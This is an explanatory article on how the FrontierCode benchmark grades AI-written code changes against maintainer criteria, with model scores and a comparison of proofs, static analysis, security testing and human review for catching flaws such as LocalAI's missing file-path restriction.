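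Some of the essential criteria concern style. In one task, the model has to create a function for warning messages and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the same place. Users would see the same text, but the solution scored zero. No test of the program's present behaviour could detect the problem, but the maintainer's objection is reasonable because later changing where the function sends its output would split the warning between two places.

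Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, with larger changes, more projects and tasks that include security repairs. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a careful developer would infer even though the instructions omit them. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

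Code that a maintainer has approved can still be incorrect or insecure. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, because Cognition's reviewers often found subtle errors in the merged change. One automated check found a vulnerability in a project's own version, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

Version 2.0 separates models more clearly than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3 44.2% on version 1.1, compared with 45.5% and 17.7% on version 2.0. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Carbon ran at a lower effort setting, so its score may understate what it can do.

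The share of changes that meet every essential criterion is at least as high as these scores, because such changes may get only partial credit. That share may still differ from the share that maintainers would merge, depending on how complete the criteria are and how well the language model applies them. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them.

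### What each method can detect

When there are too many permitted inputs to test, as with the overflow in Java's binary search, only a proof can rule out a wrong answer on all of them. A static analyser can find dangerous code in a branch that no test runs and that a reviewer might skim over. Attacking the finished program shows whether a flaw can be exploited once libraries and their settings are included, which is where the danger lay in Kimi-K3's YAML importer. A maintainer can object to code that behaves correctly today but will cause trouble later, or notice that the request itself left something out.

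LocalAI let users install a model from any file on the server, and the missing restriction would be hard to catch with any of these methods. A static analyser could trace the address a user supplies to the operation that opens the file, but it would need a rule that only the models folder is allowed. A proof would need the same rule in its specification, and for a security test, someone would have to think of trying a file outside that folder. A maintainer who knows what else the server stores seems most likely to ask for the restriction, but LocalAI's developers added it only after releasing a version without it.
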